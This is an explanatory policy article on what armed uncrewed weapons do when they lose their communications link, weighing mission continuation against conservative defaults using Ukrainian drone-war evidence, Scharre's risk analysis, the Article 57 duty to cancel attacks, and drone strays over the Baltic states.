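# What uncrewed weapons should do when communications are lost: stopping safely or finishing the mission

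## What can an uncrewed weapon do when it loses contact with its operator?

An uncrewed weapon is an armed aircraft, missile, ground vehicle or vessel with nobody on board. A person usually steers or supervises it remotely over a radio or satellite connection. Hills can block that connection, distance can weaken it, equipment can fail, and an enemy can jam it with radio noise. A lost link means that the weapon no longer exchanges usable messages with its operator. The weapon then follows its lost-link default, a behaviour that engineers, planners or the operator chose beforehand.

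Under conservative defaults, a weapon that loses contact uses no force. It may return home, wait, land, hold its fire or make itself harmless. Other defaults let it continue the mission. Under limited continuation, it may attack only a target that a person has already selected, within set limits of time and area. Under free search, it may find and attack new targets of an approved type without further human approval. The choice among these defaults is not only a matter for safety engineers, because the enemy under attack has more reason than anyone to break the link deliberately.

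### What travels over the link, and what does not

The link carries commands up from the control station and data on the aircraft's condition back down, as Fern, Rorie and Shively explain in *UAS Contingency Management*, a NASA study of how air traffic controllers cope when a drone loses contact. On an armed drone, the downward channel also carries the video the operator uses to recognise a target. Either channel can fail alone. An operator who loses only the video may still order an abort without seeing the target, but one who loses the upward channel cannot send an abort even if the video still arrives.

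An uncrewed weapon's software measures the time since the last valid message and starts its default action when that time passes a threshold. The lack of messages does not show why contact was lost. A crew may have stopped transmitting to avoid detection, so the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) advises designers to make uncrewed systems distinguish a planned loss of communications from an unexpected one.

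A drone that loses contact with its operator can still find its position by satellite navigation. Its receiver, for GPS or a similar system, computes position and time from satellite broadcasts, without transmitting anything or involving the operator. The Department of Defense therefore lists the denial of GPS and the loss of the communications link as separate hazards. A drone that loses only its link can fly itself home, and one that loses only its satellite position can still follow a pilot who steers by the video. A drone that loses both has to fall back on inertial sensors, which add up its turns and accelerations and become less accurate over time, or match the ground below against stored images.

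An enemy can attack either signal by jamming or by spoofing. In *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, describes jamming as deliberate interference that stops a receiver from locking on to the satellites, and spoofing as the broadcast of counterfeit signals that cause the receiver to compute a wrong position or time. Pilots usually notice jamming at once because their systems stop receiving. Spoofing may go unnoticed for a while, so EASA rates it the greater safety risk. The agency tells airline crews to compare the satellite position and clock with other sources. A weapon that has lost contact with its operator has no one to do this, so the comparison happens only if its software makes it.

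An enemy can also spoof the command link by sending false orders. If the weapon accepts them, its software registers a working link and does not start the lost-link default. Authentication defends against this by letting the weapon reject any order that does not come from its authorised controller.

### The defaults, one by one

Suppose an operator sends a loitering munition, a one-way armed drone that can wait over an area before it strikes, against a specific enemy air-defence radar. The radar is near the border of a third state that is not at war, and some of that state's own radars are the same model. The munition loses contact with its operator ten minutes before it arrives.

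Drones in civil airspace are typically set to return when they lose contact, according to Fern and colleagues. To do so, the aircraft needs to know its position and have a stored recovery point, a path clear of terrain and other traffic, and enough fuel. People sometimes forget to supply these. In one of the Department of Defense's examples, a drone with no return points in its navigation software keeps flying until it is out of range. Some targets are too far away for the drone to return home, so the department wants operators to be able to name alternative recovery points.

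The delay before turning back also matters. Fern and colleagues simulated procedures drawn partly from a manual for the MQ-9, a large armed drone. In one, the aircraft turned for home one minute after losing contact, and in another it turned after eight minutes. With the one-minute delay, the munition in the example turns back nine minutes short of the radar. With the eight-minute delay, it turns back two minutes short, after flying most of the way into the defended area. In both cases the radar survives and the munition carries a live warhead towards friendly troops. Many loitering munitions cannot land, so they also need a way to end the return flight, such as a parachute or a dive into empty ground. Aircraft also do not always follow the programmed procedure as their crews expect. As examples, Fern and colleagues cite the loss of an RQ-170 stealth drone in the Middle East in 2011 and a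 Fire Scout helicopter drone that entered restricted airspace around Washington in 2010.

A weapon can also loiter and try to reconnect. To do this, it must hold a position, monitor its remaining fuel or battery, and have a second default ready for when the wait ends. Skydio's *Lost Link Procedures* (2024) describes such a sequence for the X10, a small drone that is not a weapon. The drone tries to reconnect during a timeout that the operator sets, then carries out the return behaviour configured before the flight, and lands. During the timeout, it hovers if a pilot was flying it by hand, but continues any automated task it had already started. The munition in the example would circle short of the radar until contact came back or its battery ran low. Near a border, a spoofed position could shift that circle into the neutral state.

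Stopping is often the safest choice for a ground vehicle, which can halt where it is. To land safely, an aircraft needs either a stored landing site or sensors good enough to find clear ground. A boat at sea has no equivalent of parking. The Department of Defense describes an uncrewed boat whose steering cable snapped, after which it went into its preset safe state and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. A munition that lands ten minutes' flight short of an enemy radar will probably come down with its explosive intact on enemy-held ground, where soldiers may take it apart or a civilian may find it.

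Holding fire while continuing to watch requires less autonomous judgement than any form of attack, because the drone has to navigate, record and keep its weapon locked but does not have to recognise anything. The munition would fly to the radar, circle above it and film. Nobody would see the film unless contact returned or someone recovered the drone, and a one-way munition would still need some way to end its flight.

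Self-neutralisation means that the weapon makes itself harmless, either by blowing itself up or by disabling its fuze, the device that sets off the warhead. This requires a reliable trigger and, for an aircraft, some information about what is below. The Department of Defense says the method should damage no other uncrewed systems and leave no unexploded ordnance. It also says the weapon should alert the operator before destroying itself, which it cannot do once the link is lost. The munition would explode in the air or fall with a disabled fuze, and where it fell could matter a good deal so close to a neutral border.

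The weapon may instead continue along its planned route. Fern and colleagues include this among the procedures in use, with the drone keeping to its programmed course and air traffic controllers knowing where it is going. The weapon needs only its position and the route. In the example, it arrives over the radar's coordinates on time, and what it does next depends on how the planners ended the route. If the route ends with a dive onto those coordinates, continuing means attacking, even if the crew has driven the radar away and a civilian lorry has parked in its place.

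Limited continuation adds a check before the strike. The weapon carries a description of the one target its operator selected, which might be a location, an image or a pattern of radar emissions, along with a boundary and a deadline. It needs a position accurate enough to respect the boundary, a clock for the deadline, and a sensor that can match the object below to the description. The munition flies its ten minutes, looks for that radar at that site, and dives if it finds a match before the deadline. Otherwise, it switches to a conservative default. The check covers the target but not necessarily its surroundings. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that target recognition in existing weapons could mostly pick out only large, well-defined military objects such as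 tanks and radars. It could not detect whether civilians were nearby, and false detections rose in bad weather and against cluttered backgrounds. Sensors and software have improved a great deal since, but an operator who approved the strike before the link failed still based that decision on how the scene looked at the time.

Free search is the most demanding option. The weapon needs a library of target types, a set area and period in which to search, and recognition reliable enough to identify each new object without the operator. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that, in 2017, loitering weapons were the only offensive type known to be capable of acquiring and engaging targets without help, with people setting the loitering time, area and target category in advance. If the selected radar has switched off or moved, the munition in the example searches for another of the same model. It may find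 a second enemy radar that the operator would have wanted to attack, but it may also find one beside a hospital, or one belonging to the neighbour if the search area or the position is slightly wrong. Striking either of the last two could be an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack.

### Movement and force are separate settings

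People often describe a default only by the weapon's movement, as in "it returns to base", which leaves open what the weapon may do with its warhead or missiles on the way. The Department of Defense gives the example of a drone set to return to base on lost link. The link drops just after the crew orders the drone to fire, with its weapons already energised. The return setting turns the aircraft round but does not cancel the order to fire. The department advises deciding in advance which state the aircraft and its weapons should go to, and considering a limit on how long a command or an undelivered message stays valid.

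The phrase "safe state" is also ambiguous, because the Department of Defense uses it in two senses. Its glossary defines a safe state as one in which the system can do no harm to people or other entities. Its main discussion uses the phrase for a state with an acceptable level of risk for the task and surroundings, so "weapons armed" is unsafe in a depot but safe during an attack. An engineer following the instruction "revert to a safe state" will lock or disable the weapon under the glossary's definition, but could leave a munition armed on its way to the radar under the looser one.

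Each default therefore needs two instructions.

| Default | Movement setting | Force setting that has to go with it |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Fly to a recovery point | Locked, with pending fire orders cancelled |
| Loiter and retry | Circle or hover until a timer ends | Locked |
| Land | Descend or halt, at a preset site if possible | Locked or disabled |
| Hold fire but keep watching | Continue the route or circle | Locked, with sensors on |
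| Self-neutralisation | End the flight where debris does least harm | Warhead destroyed or fuze disabled |
| Fly on | Follow the planned route | Must be stated, since the route may end in a strike |
| Limited continuation | Go to the selected target | Open for that target until a limit is reached |
| Free search | Search an area | Open for any target of the approved type |

Faults in these settings also have different consequences. A fault in the movement setting puts the weapon in the wrong place, perhaps across a border, while a fault in the force setting can kill someone. So a commander might reasonably let a drone fly on for ten minutes with its warhead locked, in the hope of regaining contact.

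### How a default can change the class of a weapon

Governments sort these weapons by how they choose targets. Most discussions start from the definitions in the US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the 2012 wording was the same except that it said "human operator", and that the department still defines an operator as a person. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. However, Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

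The Department of Defense uses "specific target group" to mean a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla, rather than a type of target, such as a given model of tank. An operator who chooses "that radar, at that site" has therefore selected a target, but one who chooses "any radar of that model in this area" has not.

The munition is therefore semi-autonomous if its default is limited continuation, and it remains so during the ten minutes of silence because a person chose the radar it is flying towards. If the default is changed to free search, it becomes an autonomous weapon, even though it has the same airframe, seeker and warhead and looks no different from outside. The operator may approve every target while the link holds, and the munition uses its autonomous mode only when nobody can watch it.

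It can also become unclear whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous even when its software stays the same. The Department of Defense classes homing munitions that lock on to a target after launch as semi-autonomous, so long as tactics and procedures maximise the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. In an area where radars move around, that condition is easier to meet if a lone radar has just been sighted than if the sighting is ten minutes old.

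A lost link also affects weapons that are autonomous from the start. The Department of Defense has a category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets but let a person stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. If that person supervises over a link, losing the link ends the supervision, and only the weapon's default response to a lost link can then stop the attack. US policy requires senior officials to approve most weapons with an autonomous mode, even if they also have a semi-autonomous one, so a line in a mission file can determine whether a weapon needs their approval.

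## What is the military case for finishing the mission?

Some armed forces want weapons to carry on after losing contact because they expect a capable enemy to break the link. American drone crews seldom had this problem in earlier wars. Atherton (2018) wrote in *To understand autonomous weapons think about electronic warfare* that remotely piloted aircraft are "an anomaly of open skies" because they depend on a sky without hostile aircraft and a radio spectrum without interference.

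The war in Ukraine removed both conditions, and Swope (2024), in *Bring on the unstoppable rise of thinking war machines*, concluded that machines must be able to fight alone. Swope works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He accepts that better equipment can resist jamming, but argues that what works one week may be obsolete the next, so jamming will sometimes succeed. Soldiers who lose contact with headquarters can still fight and win because they usually know their commander's intent, but remotely operated machines stop working when they lose contact.

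An enemy can therefore defeat such a machine without shooting it down, and each success gives that enemy more reason to jam. Jammers overpower the radio signals by transmitting at 50 watts or more, far above the drone's and the pilot's own transmitters, according to РБК-Україна's *Штучний інтелект та "автопілот"*, a Ukrainian news report from July 2026 that relies partly on the drone maker TAF Industries. Blocking either the pilot's commands or the drone's video is enough to defeat the drone.

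Distance also helps the defender. Some Russian jammers protect a single valuable object within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study based on dozens of interviews with drone makers and Ukrainian officers. Jajcay (2025) writes in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, an account of six months as a volunteer in a Ukrainian drone team, that the pilot may be as far as 10 kilometres away. (FPV, or first-person-view, drones are small, usually single-use quadcopters that a pilot flies through video goggles.) In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. At equal transmitting power, a drone 250 metres from the jammer and 10 kilometres from its pilot would receive the jammer's signal about 1,600 times more strongly than the pilot's.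 Links therefore tend to fail close to the target, often after the pilot has picked it out.

If a weapon stops when it loses communications, its task goes undone or falls to people. Russia has far more soldiers than Ukraine, and Ukrainian officials told CSIS that their central aim is to take their own soldiers out of direct combat. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered all of these machines remotely. If the Russians had jammed them, the Ukrainians would have had to call off the attack or send soldiers. Dependence on drones has grown since then. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, puts their share of battlefield strikes at 95% (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). He is campaigning for an "Army of Robots", so he has a reason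 to prefer a high number.

An abandoned strike does not always lead to deaths, though. Most of Jajcay's sorties were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit, and he could not remember striking one out of mortar range. A sortie cost about $500 in materiel and a mortar shell less than $100. If drones like his had stopped every time they were jammed, other weapons could have hit most of their targets. The argument that abandoned strikes lead to deaths is much stronger for drones that attack supply convoys 100 kilometres behind the front, where mortars and most artillery cannot reach.

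### The danger of turning back or landing

Conservative defaults can also harm the side that uses them. A drone that flies straight home shows anyone tracking it where its crew is, and the crew of a small drone may be only a few kilometres from the front. Artillery or another drone can then attack the launch site. Nobody seems to have published a count of crews lost this way, so it is hard to judge how serious the danger is. Planners can reduce the danger by sending the drone to a recovery point away from the crew, but then somebody has to fetch it.

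One argument for finishing the mission is that a drone that lands on enemy-held ground may be captured and its design copied. Enemies can copy captured hardware within weeks, according to CSIS, but encryption makes the onboard software much slower to copy. The VGI-9, a widely used guidance module, also requires a PIN before each mission, so a captor cannot use its targeting function. Encryption and self-neutralisation both weaken the argument about capture. Attacking does not always prevent capture either. In about 10% of Jajcay's sorties, the drone hit its target but the warhead failed to explode.

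Many cheap drones cannot follow a conservative default. The FPV drones in Jajcay's team had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation, and they could not really hover, so a jammed one fell. If such a drone doesn't finish its attack, it will often crash near the target with a live warhead, which is not obviously safer.

### What jamming costs and what onboard guidance recovers

The usual remedy in Ukraine is terminal guidance, software that steers the drone over the last stretch of flight. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and turns on the software. It then follows the target's image from frame to frame and corrects the flight path until impact, even if the pilot loses the connection. According to CSIS, these systems lock on from about 1 kilometre away in combat and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions, well outside a jammer's 300-metre range.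 This is a limited form of finishing the mission, because the software steers only the last kilometre or two.

If jamming weakens the VGI-9's signal earlier in the flight, the pilot can also switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has flown through the jammed zone. The pilot then takes over again and looks for a target.

The most detailed figures on losses come from Jajcay's log of his team's sorties in 2024 and 2025. Of these sorties, 43% hit the intended target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31%, unannounced Ukrainian jamming about 3%, and interference from other drones at least 3%. The hit rate falls to between 20% and 30% if the count includes missions the team turned down because of weather, technical problems or interference. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer now studying for a doctorate, discloses no product to sell. His log covers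 a single team in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting, and he attributes some losses to commanders who insisted on flying when they had good reason to expect jamming.

The best-known figures on the benefit of guidance come from the CSIS study. It reported that autonomous navigation raised the rate of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, reducing the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. CSIS did not measure this itself, but interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were right. Some of the companies in the study sell guidance modules. The ranges are also loose. CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, but going from 10% to 80% would be eight times. Interviewees estimated that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without guidance, so their gain would be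 much smaller.

Jajcay's log allows a rough check of the CSIS figures. If enemy jamming had brought down none of his team's drones, and the 31% lost to it had done as well as the rest, the hit rate would have risen from 43% to about 62%. That is a large gain, but still short of 70–80%. Guidance can also help with pilot error, moving vehicles, a video delay of two or three seconds, and the loss of signal behind hills and buildings as a drone descends. Jajcay's pilots dealt with this loss of signal by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and hoping that inertia would carry it there. The CSIS figures are therefore possible, but probably optimistic for a competent team.

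Later accounts agree that guidance works after the link fails, but they don't give a hit rate. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) describes a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank. The pilot, from Ukraine's 58th brigade and with the call sign Mex, said in November 2025 that his team could not have hit it without the extra guidance. Industry figures in the same article had reason to praise the software, but they said that it often still needed improvement and that results depended on battlefield conditions.

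By August 2026 the technique had spread to larger drones. In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst and former drone operator in Ukraine's 413th regiment of unmanned systems, describes how it works on the Hornet, a loitering munition made by the US company Perennial Autonomy. He says the Hornet can lose its Starlink satellite connection in a steep dive, and its target lock then finishes the attack. Zhluktenko speaks for a unit that uses these drones, not a company that sells them, though the unit also has some interest in advertising its successes. The defence journalist David Axe argues in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) that terminal guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described.

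### How many drones have it?

Guidance of this kind was rare until recently. Breaking Defense reported in early 2024 that AI-assisted drones had made no measurable difference on either side after four months of trials at the front. Ukraine ordered 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year out of nearly 2 million in total, or about 0.5%, according to CSIS. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, still judged that neither side was using AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. That November, Pavlov and Hunder counted dozens of systems in use in Ukraine, some installed in thousands of drones.

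Axe dates large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 on short-range FPV drones and to 2026 on mid-range drones, but gives no percentage. The firmest figure for 2026 covers only one model, the Hornet. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* that, according to an unnamed defence source, Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to early September, and most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. Ukraine can build more than 8 million FPV drones a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), but no comparable figure shows how many of those carry guidance. Terminal guidance now seems common on Ukraine's mid-range drones, while the share of FPV drones that have it could be anywhere from a few per cent to a majority.

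Price is unlikely to be the obstacle. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its module for FPV drones cost around $50 to $100. That would add 10% to 20% to the $500 cost of one of Jajcay's sorties. The module would therefore pay for itself if it raised the hit rate by even a few percentage points.

### Have homing missiles already settled the question?

Supporters of continuation often point out that armed forces accepted it long ago. Nobody steers a heat-seeking missile after launch. Swope's examples also include torpedoes, naval mines and the Harpy, an Israeli drone that homes in on radar emissions. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) add the American Shrike anti-radar missile, the Brimstone anti-tank missile and the LRASM, a long-range missile that can pick out particular ships in a group. They describe these weapons as making the final selection of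 targets within tight limits that people have already set. They distinguish them from weapons that become autonomous only when the link fails, but think both kinds raise much the same worries about reliability, predictability and mistaken targets.

The comparison holds well for a missile fired at a chosen target. A fighter pilot picks out an aircraft and launches a missile that chases it, much as an FPV pilot picks out a lorry and flips a switch that makes the drone chase it. Both are limited continuation, so anyone who accepts the first would need a special reason to reject the second. Time could be such a reason, because a short-range missile reaches its target within seconds, while a loitering munition might strike half an hour after anyone last looked at the scene.

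This precedent does not support free search, in which nobody has chosen the target. The Harpy and the naval mine are closer to it, because no person picks the individual radar or ship, but each reacts to a single kind of signal. Swope himself writes that such weapons follow "a very tight script", and he compares a mine going off to a Venus flytrap closing. Yet he wants machines that decide what to destroy and whom to kill in ambiguous conditions. A camera-guided weapon looking for military lorries has to tell them from civilian ones, and decades of experience with heat-seeking missiles are no evidence that it can.

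A better military argument for free search is that terminal guidance requires a pilot to lock on to a target that appears on the video. Russia's border defences include a strip of jammers some 60 kilometres deep, according to CSIS, so a drone may have no usable link where its target is. Planners can select an oil refinery before launch and load images of it into the drone, but they cannot do this for a convoy that has not yet set off. The commander must either let the drone search for the convoy or give up on it.

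Some forces are already moving this way, although good evidence about results is scarce. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Khartiia brigade uses Bumblebee drones that can work under jamming with or without a pilot. It also reports that a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, and that the wreckage showed the drone had chosen its own target. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a figure in Ukraine's defence industry, that ten drones in a test cut their own link, searched for targets and struck them with no human input. These accounts suggest that free search is technically possible, but they do not include hit rates, so they cannot show that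 it works better than having a pilot choose the target.

It is unclear whether the Hornet, after losing its link, continues to a target its operator chose or searches for its own. Zhluktenko says that the operator makes the final choice of target, while Rozouvan describes an optical system that detects, tracks and engages targets autonomously. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that Perennial Autonomy declined to comment on the drone's piloting system. Until it is known which default the Hornet uses, its success is good evidence for continuing the mission after the link is lost, but not specifically for free search.

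Some people close to the technology doubt that armies want drones to search for targets on their own. Valle (2026) reports in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that pilots in Ukraine still fly the drones by hand until the final approach, and that full autonomy may be possible but is hardly desirable militarily. РБК-Україна likewise concludes that people cannot trust AI to choose targets, because it might hit a civilian or a civilian vehicle.

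### Could armies keep the link instead?

The main reply to this argument is that armies can protect the link, for example with better radios, and leave the decision with a person. The X2, an early drone that the US company Skydio sent to Ukraine, used fixed frequencies and did badly against Russian jamming. Its successor, the X10D, can resist jamming, and Skydio has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine. In 2024 another US company, Shield AI, demonstrated its V-BAT reconnaissance drone against seven powerful jammers at once. The V-BAT later flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and sent back the position of an air-defence battery, which Ukrainian rockets then struck. The V-BATs then relied on stronger transmitters and frequency hopping, though in the demonstrations they also carried software for finding their position without GPS. These accounts, collected by CSIS, come largely from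 the drones' makers.

Satellite navigation uses a different signal from the control link, but militaries also jam it and develop countermeasures, and the jammers do not always stay ahead. Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and researchers credit modernised satellite equipment, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026).

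Good radios are hard to supply in the numbers the war in Ukraine uses up. Ukraine ordered more than 200 drones from Shield AI when the company could build only 120 a year. FPV drones are cheap partly because they use simple analogue radios, and Jajcay found that digital transmission and frequency hopping were still rare on them in 2025. As many as a dozen teams might compete for a handful of frequencies, and a team sometimes waited half an hour for a free one.

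A drone can be controlled through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. It unwinds the thin glass fibre behind it as it flies, and the fibre carries the commands and the video. Jammers cannot affect the fibre and hills do not block it. Because the drone has no radio transmitter draining its battery, it can also land beside a road and wait for hours until a vehicle passes, with its pilot watching all the time.

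Armies have adopted fibre quickly. It now guides 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* gave lower shares in April 2026, 32% for Ukraine's drones overall and 24% for Russia's, without explaining where the numbers came from. Even the lower figures are evidence against the view that jamming leaves no choice but autonomy, because they show that a large part of both forces has found a way to keep a person in control until impact at short range.

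The cable has its own limits. Jajcay reported in 2025 that 10 kilometres of it roughly doubled the price of a drone, whereas a guidance module adds perhaps a fifth. Production could not keep up with demand, though supply seems to have improved a good deal since, judging by the National Guard's figures. The drone also has to lift the whole spool, so each extra kilometre of range leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries. It cannot circle a target or double back without risking a tangle, and some pilots Jajcay knew refused to use fibre for these reasons. The pilot can lose control if the cable snags, so even a fibre-guided drone needs a lost-link default.

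Range is the most important limit on fibre-guided drones. Russian developers have tried to overcome it by using these drones to relay radio signals to other drones, which reportedly extends the reach of tactical drones to as much as 60 kilometres, according to the Institute for the Study of War. An enemy can still jam the final radio link. The Hornet flies more than 200 kilometres, much too far for a cable, so its crew depends on a satellite signal that may disappear in the final dive.

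## What is the safety and escalation case for stopping?

The case for stopping is that once a weapon is out of contact, people can no longer correct a mistake, call off an attack when civilians appear, or pass on news of a ceasefire.

Suppose again that a munition loses contact ten minutes short of an enemy radar near a neutral border, and its operator notices a minute later that they mistyped the coordinates. With a working link, they could fix the error in seconds. Without one, the munition flies on to the wrong place. Or suppose the coordinates are right, but an ambulance pulls up beside the radar in the ninth minute. An operator watching the video would probably break off the attack, but a munition under limited continuation recognises the radar and dives.

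A ceasefire makes every target off limits at once. Planners can program a known truce into a weapon as a deadline, but not one that governments agree to after launch. The risk that a truce begins mid-mission is small for a ten-minute flight and much larger for weapons that stay out longer. Four Ukrainian naval drones that lost contact in June 2026 did not explode until the next day. If such a boat hit a ship after a truce had begun, the other side would struggle to tell whether the cause was a radio failure or a deliberate violation.

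A working link does not guarantee a good decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorising fire on the wrong location. Two Rangers were hurt, although radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team had all supported the decision. He still wants people to make the lethal decisions in close ground combat, where soldiers have to infer intent from context, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. Good communications did not prevent his mistake, but he learned of it from a radio call. In the analysis of risk, this more modest benefit of communications, finding out in time to limit the damage, matters most.

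### How harm builds up before anyone can intervene

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compares weapons that wait for a person's approval with weapons that do not. Its central concept is damage potential, the harm a malfunctioning weapon could do before a person can correct it. This depends on how destructive the weapon is, where it operates, how fast it attacks, how far it can reach, how much ammunition it has, and how long a person needs to notice the fault and act.

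That time depends on the kind of control. A person can halt a semi-autonomous weapon after one bad strike, while a supervised weapon keeps attacking until somebody notices the problem and sends a command. Nobody can correct a fully autonomous weapon during its task, usually, Scharre presumes, because it lacks communications. A supervised weapon that keeps choosing targets after losing its link is therefore as risky as a fully autonomous one, even if nothing on board has broken.

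Scharre gives no formula, but a simple one captures much of his argument. The largest number of wrong strikes before anyone can intervene is roughly

N × min(m, r × t)

where N is the number of weapons with the same flaw, m is the number of shots each one carries, r is the rate at which each attacks, and t is the time until a person can stop it. Suppose a reusable drone carries eight missiles and a fault makes it attack a wrong target every five minutes. An operator who intervenes after five minutes limits the damage to about one strike. If the link stays down for an hour, the drone can fire all eight.

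A one-way munition can strike only once, so a longer loss of communications cannot increase the number of strikes it makes. It can still make that strike less accurate, because the target area has had more time to change. The main danger with one-way munitions comes from using many of them. Identical weapons run the same software, and Scharre warns that a flaw in one is likely to be present in all of them. If an army launches 500 munitions with the same flaw and the first goes wrong, operators with working links can abort those still in the air. Without links, the army can only hold back munitions it has not yet launched.

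Scharre gives an example of how a shared software flaw can make many machines fail at once. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line and all of their onboard computer systems shut down. Testing had not revealed how the software would react to the date line. Scharre also cites estimates that rigorous testing leaves 0.1 to 0.5 errors in every 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the more than 20 million lines in an F-35 fighter would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Most would presumably be harmless, but testers cannot run every combination of conditions to find the rest.

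Scharre's argument is theoretical, written before weapons like these were common. He gives no measured rate of wrong strikes, so his analysis covers how bad a failure could become but not how often to expect one. The argument is strong against free search as the lost-link default for a reusable drone with many missiles, but much weaker against limited continuation for a munition with one warhead, one selected target and ten minutes to fly, because those limits already cap the damage. Large salvos are the exception, because even tightly limited munitions could all share the same fault.

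### The duty to call off an attack

One duty in the law of war seems to depend on the communications link. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires armed forces to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection. They must do the same if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty. The United States is not, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

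Lawyers disagree about whether careful planning before launch can satisfy this duty. Those who think it can point out that nobody can recall an artillery shell, and that armies have fired shells lawfully for as long as the treaty has existed. The article also does not say to whom the problem must become apparent. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* holds that these rules bind people rather than weapons. On this reading, a commander who checks the target, picks a place without civilians and sets a short deadline has complied with the law. That remains true even if the link then fails and an ambulance arrives, because nobody who could have stopped the attack knew about the ambulance, however terrible the result may be.

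The opposing argument is that a force could make the duty meaningless by choosing weapons that nobody can call back. A shell lands within a minute or two, whereas a munition left to find its own targets might search for hours over roads that civilians use, and its planners know this when they launch it. The International Committee of the Red Cross moved toward this view in 2021, when it asked governments to require that people supervise autonomous weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

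The comparison with shells is fair for short flights against isolated targets, but it weakens as flights get longer and targets are closer to roads. It also overlooks that when a weapon normally has a link, a commander may approve a strike near a village precisely because the operator can abort it. If the link fails, the attack goes ahead without the precaution that justified it. Planners who expect jamming should therefore set a conservative default for any strike they would not approve without the ability to abort.

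Software could perform part of the duty. Limited continuation already makes a weapon break off its attack if the object below does not match the selected target, and better sensors could make it break off when people are close by. Judging whether civilian harm would be excessive is harder, because it depends on how much the target still matters to the wider operation, which may have changed since the weapon last received a message.

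### The drones over the Baltic states and Finland

In 2026, armed drones from Ukraine's attacks on north-western Russia repeatedly flew over countries that were not at war. *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, counted 39 Ukrainian drones in Estonian airspace on 12 days, and that six of these drones fell on Estonian territory. One hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in March. Ukraine used thousands of drones against targets near Estonia over the same period, so fewer than 2% strayed into the country, perhaps far fewer.

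Even a small share caused much disruption. On the night of 1 September, Estonia detected around a dozen drones near its border, and one flew towards Narva. Estonia activated its ground-based air defences, warned the public and had Turkish fighters take off from Ämari air base (Myronyshena, 2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). The drone heading for Narva turned back before the border. Another entered south-eastern Estonia half an hour later, and the alert lasted until about 5.30 a.m.

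Finland has had strays too, and it issued drone warnings on the night before 11 November. At least four drones entered Baltic airspace that night, and NATO scrambled jets. Authorities in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia told people to take shelter, and one warning covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). Nobody reported injuries in the Baltic states. On 27 November, Latvia launched an interceptor drone after another intruder briefly crossed its eastern border. The interceptor returned without establishing where the intruder came from (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

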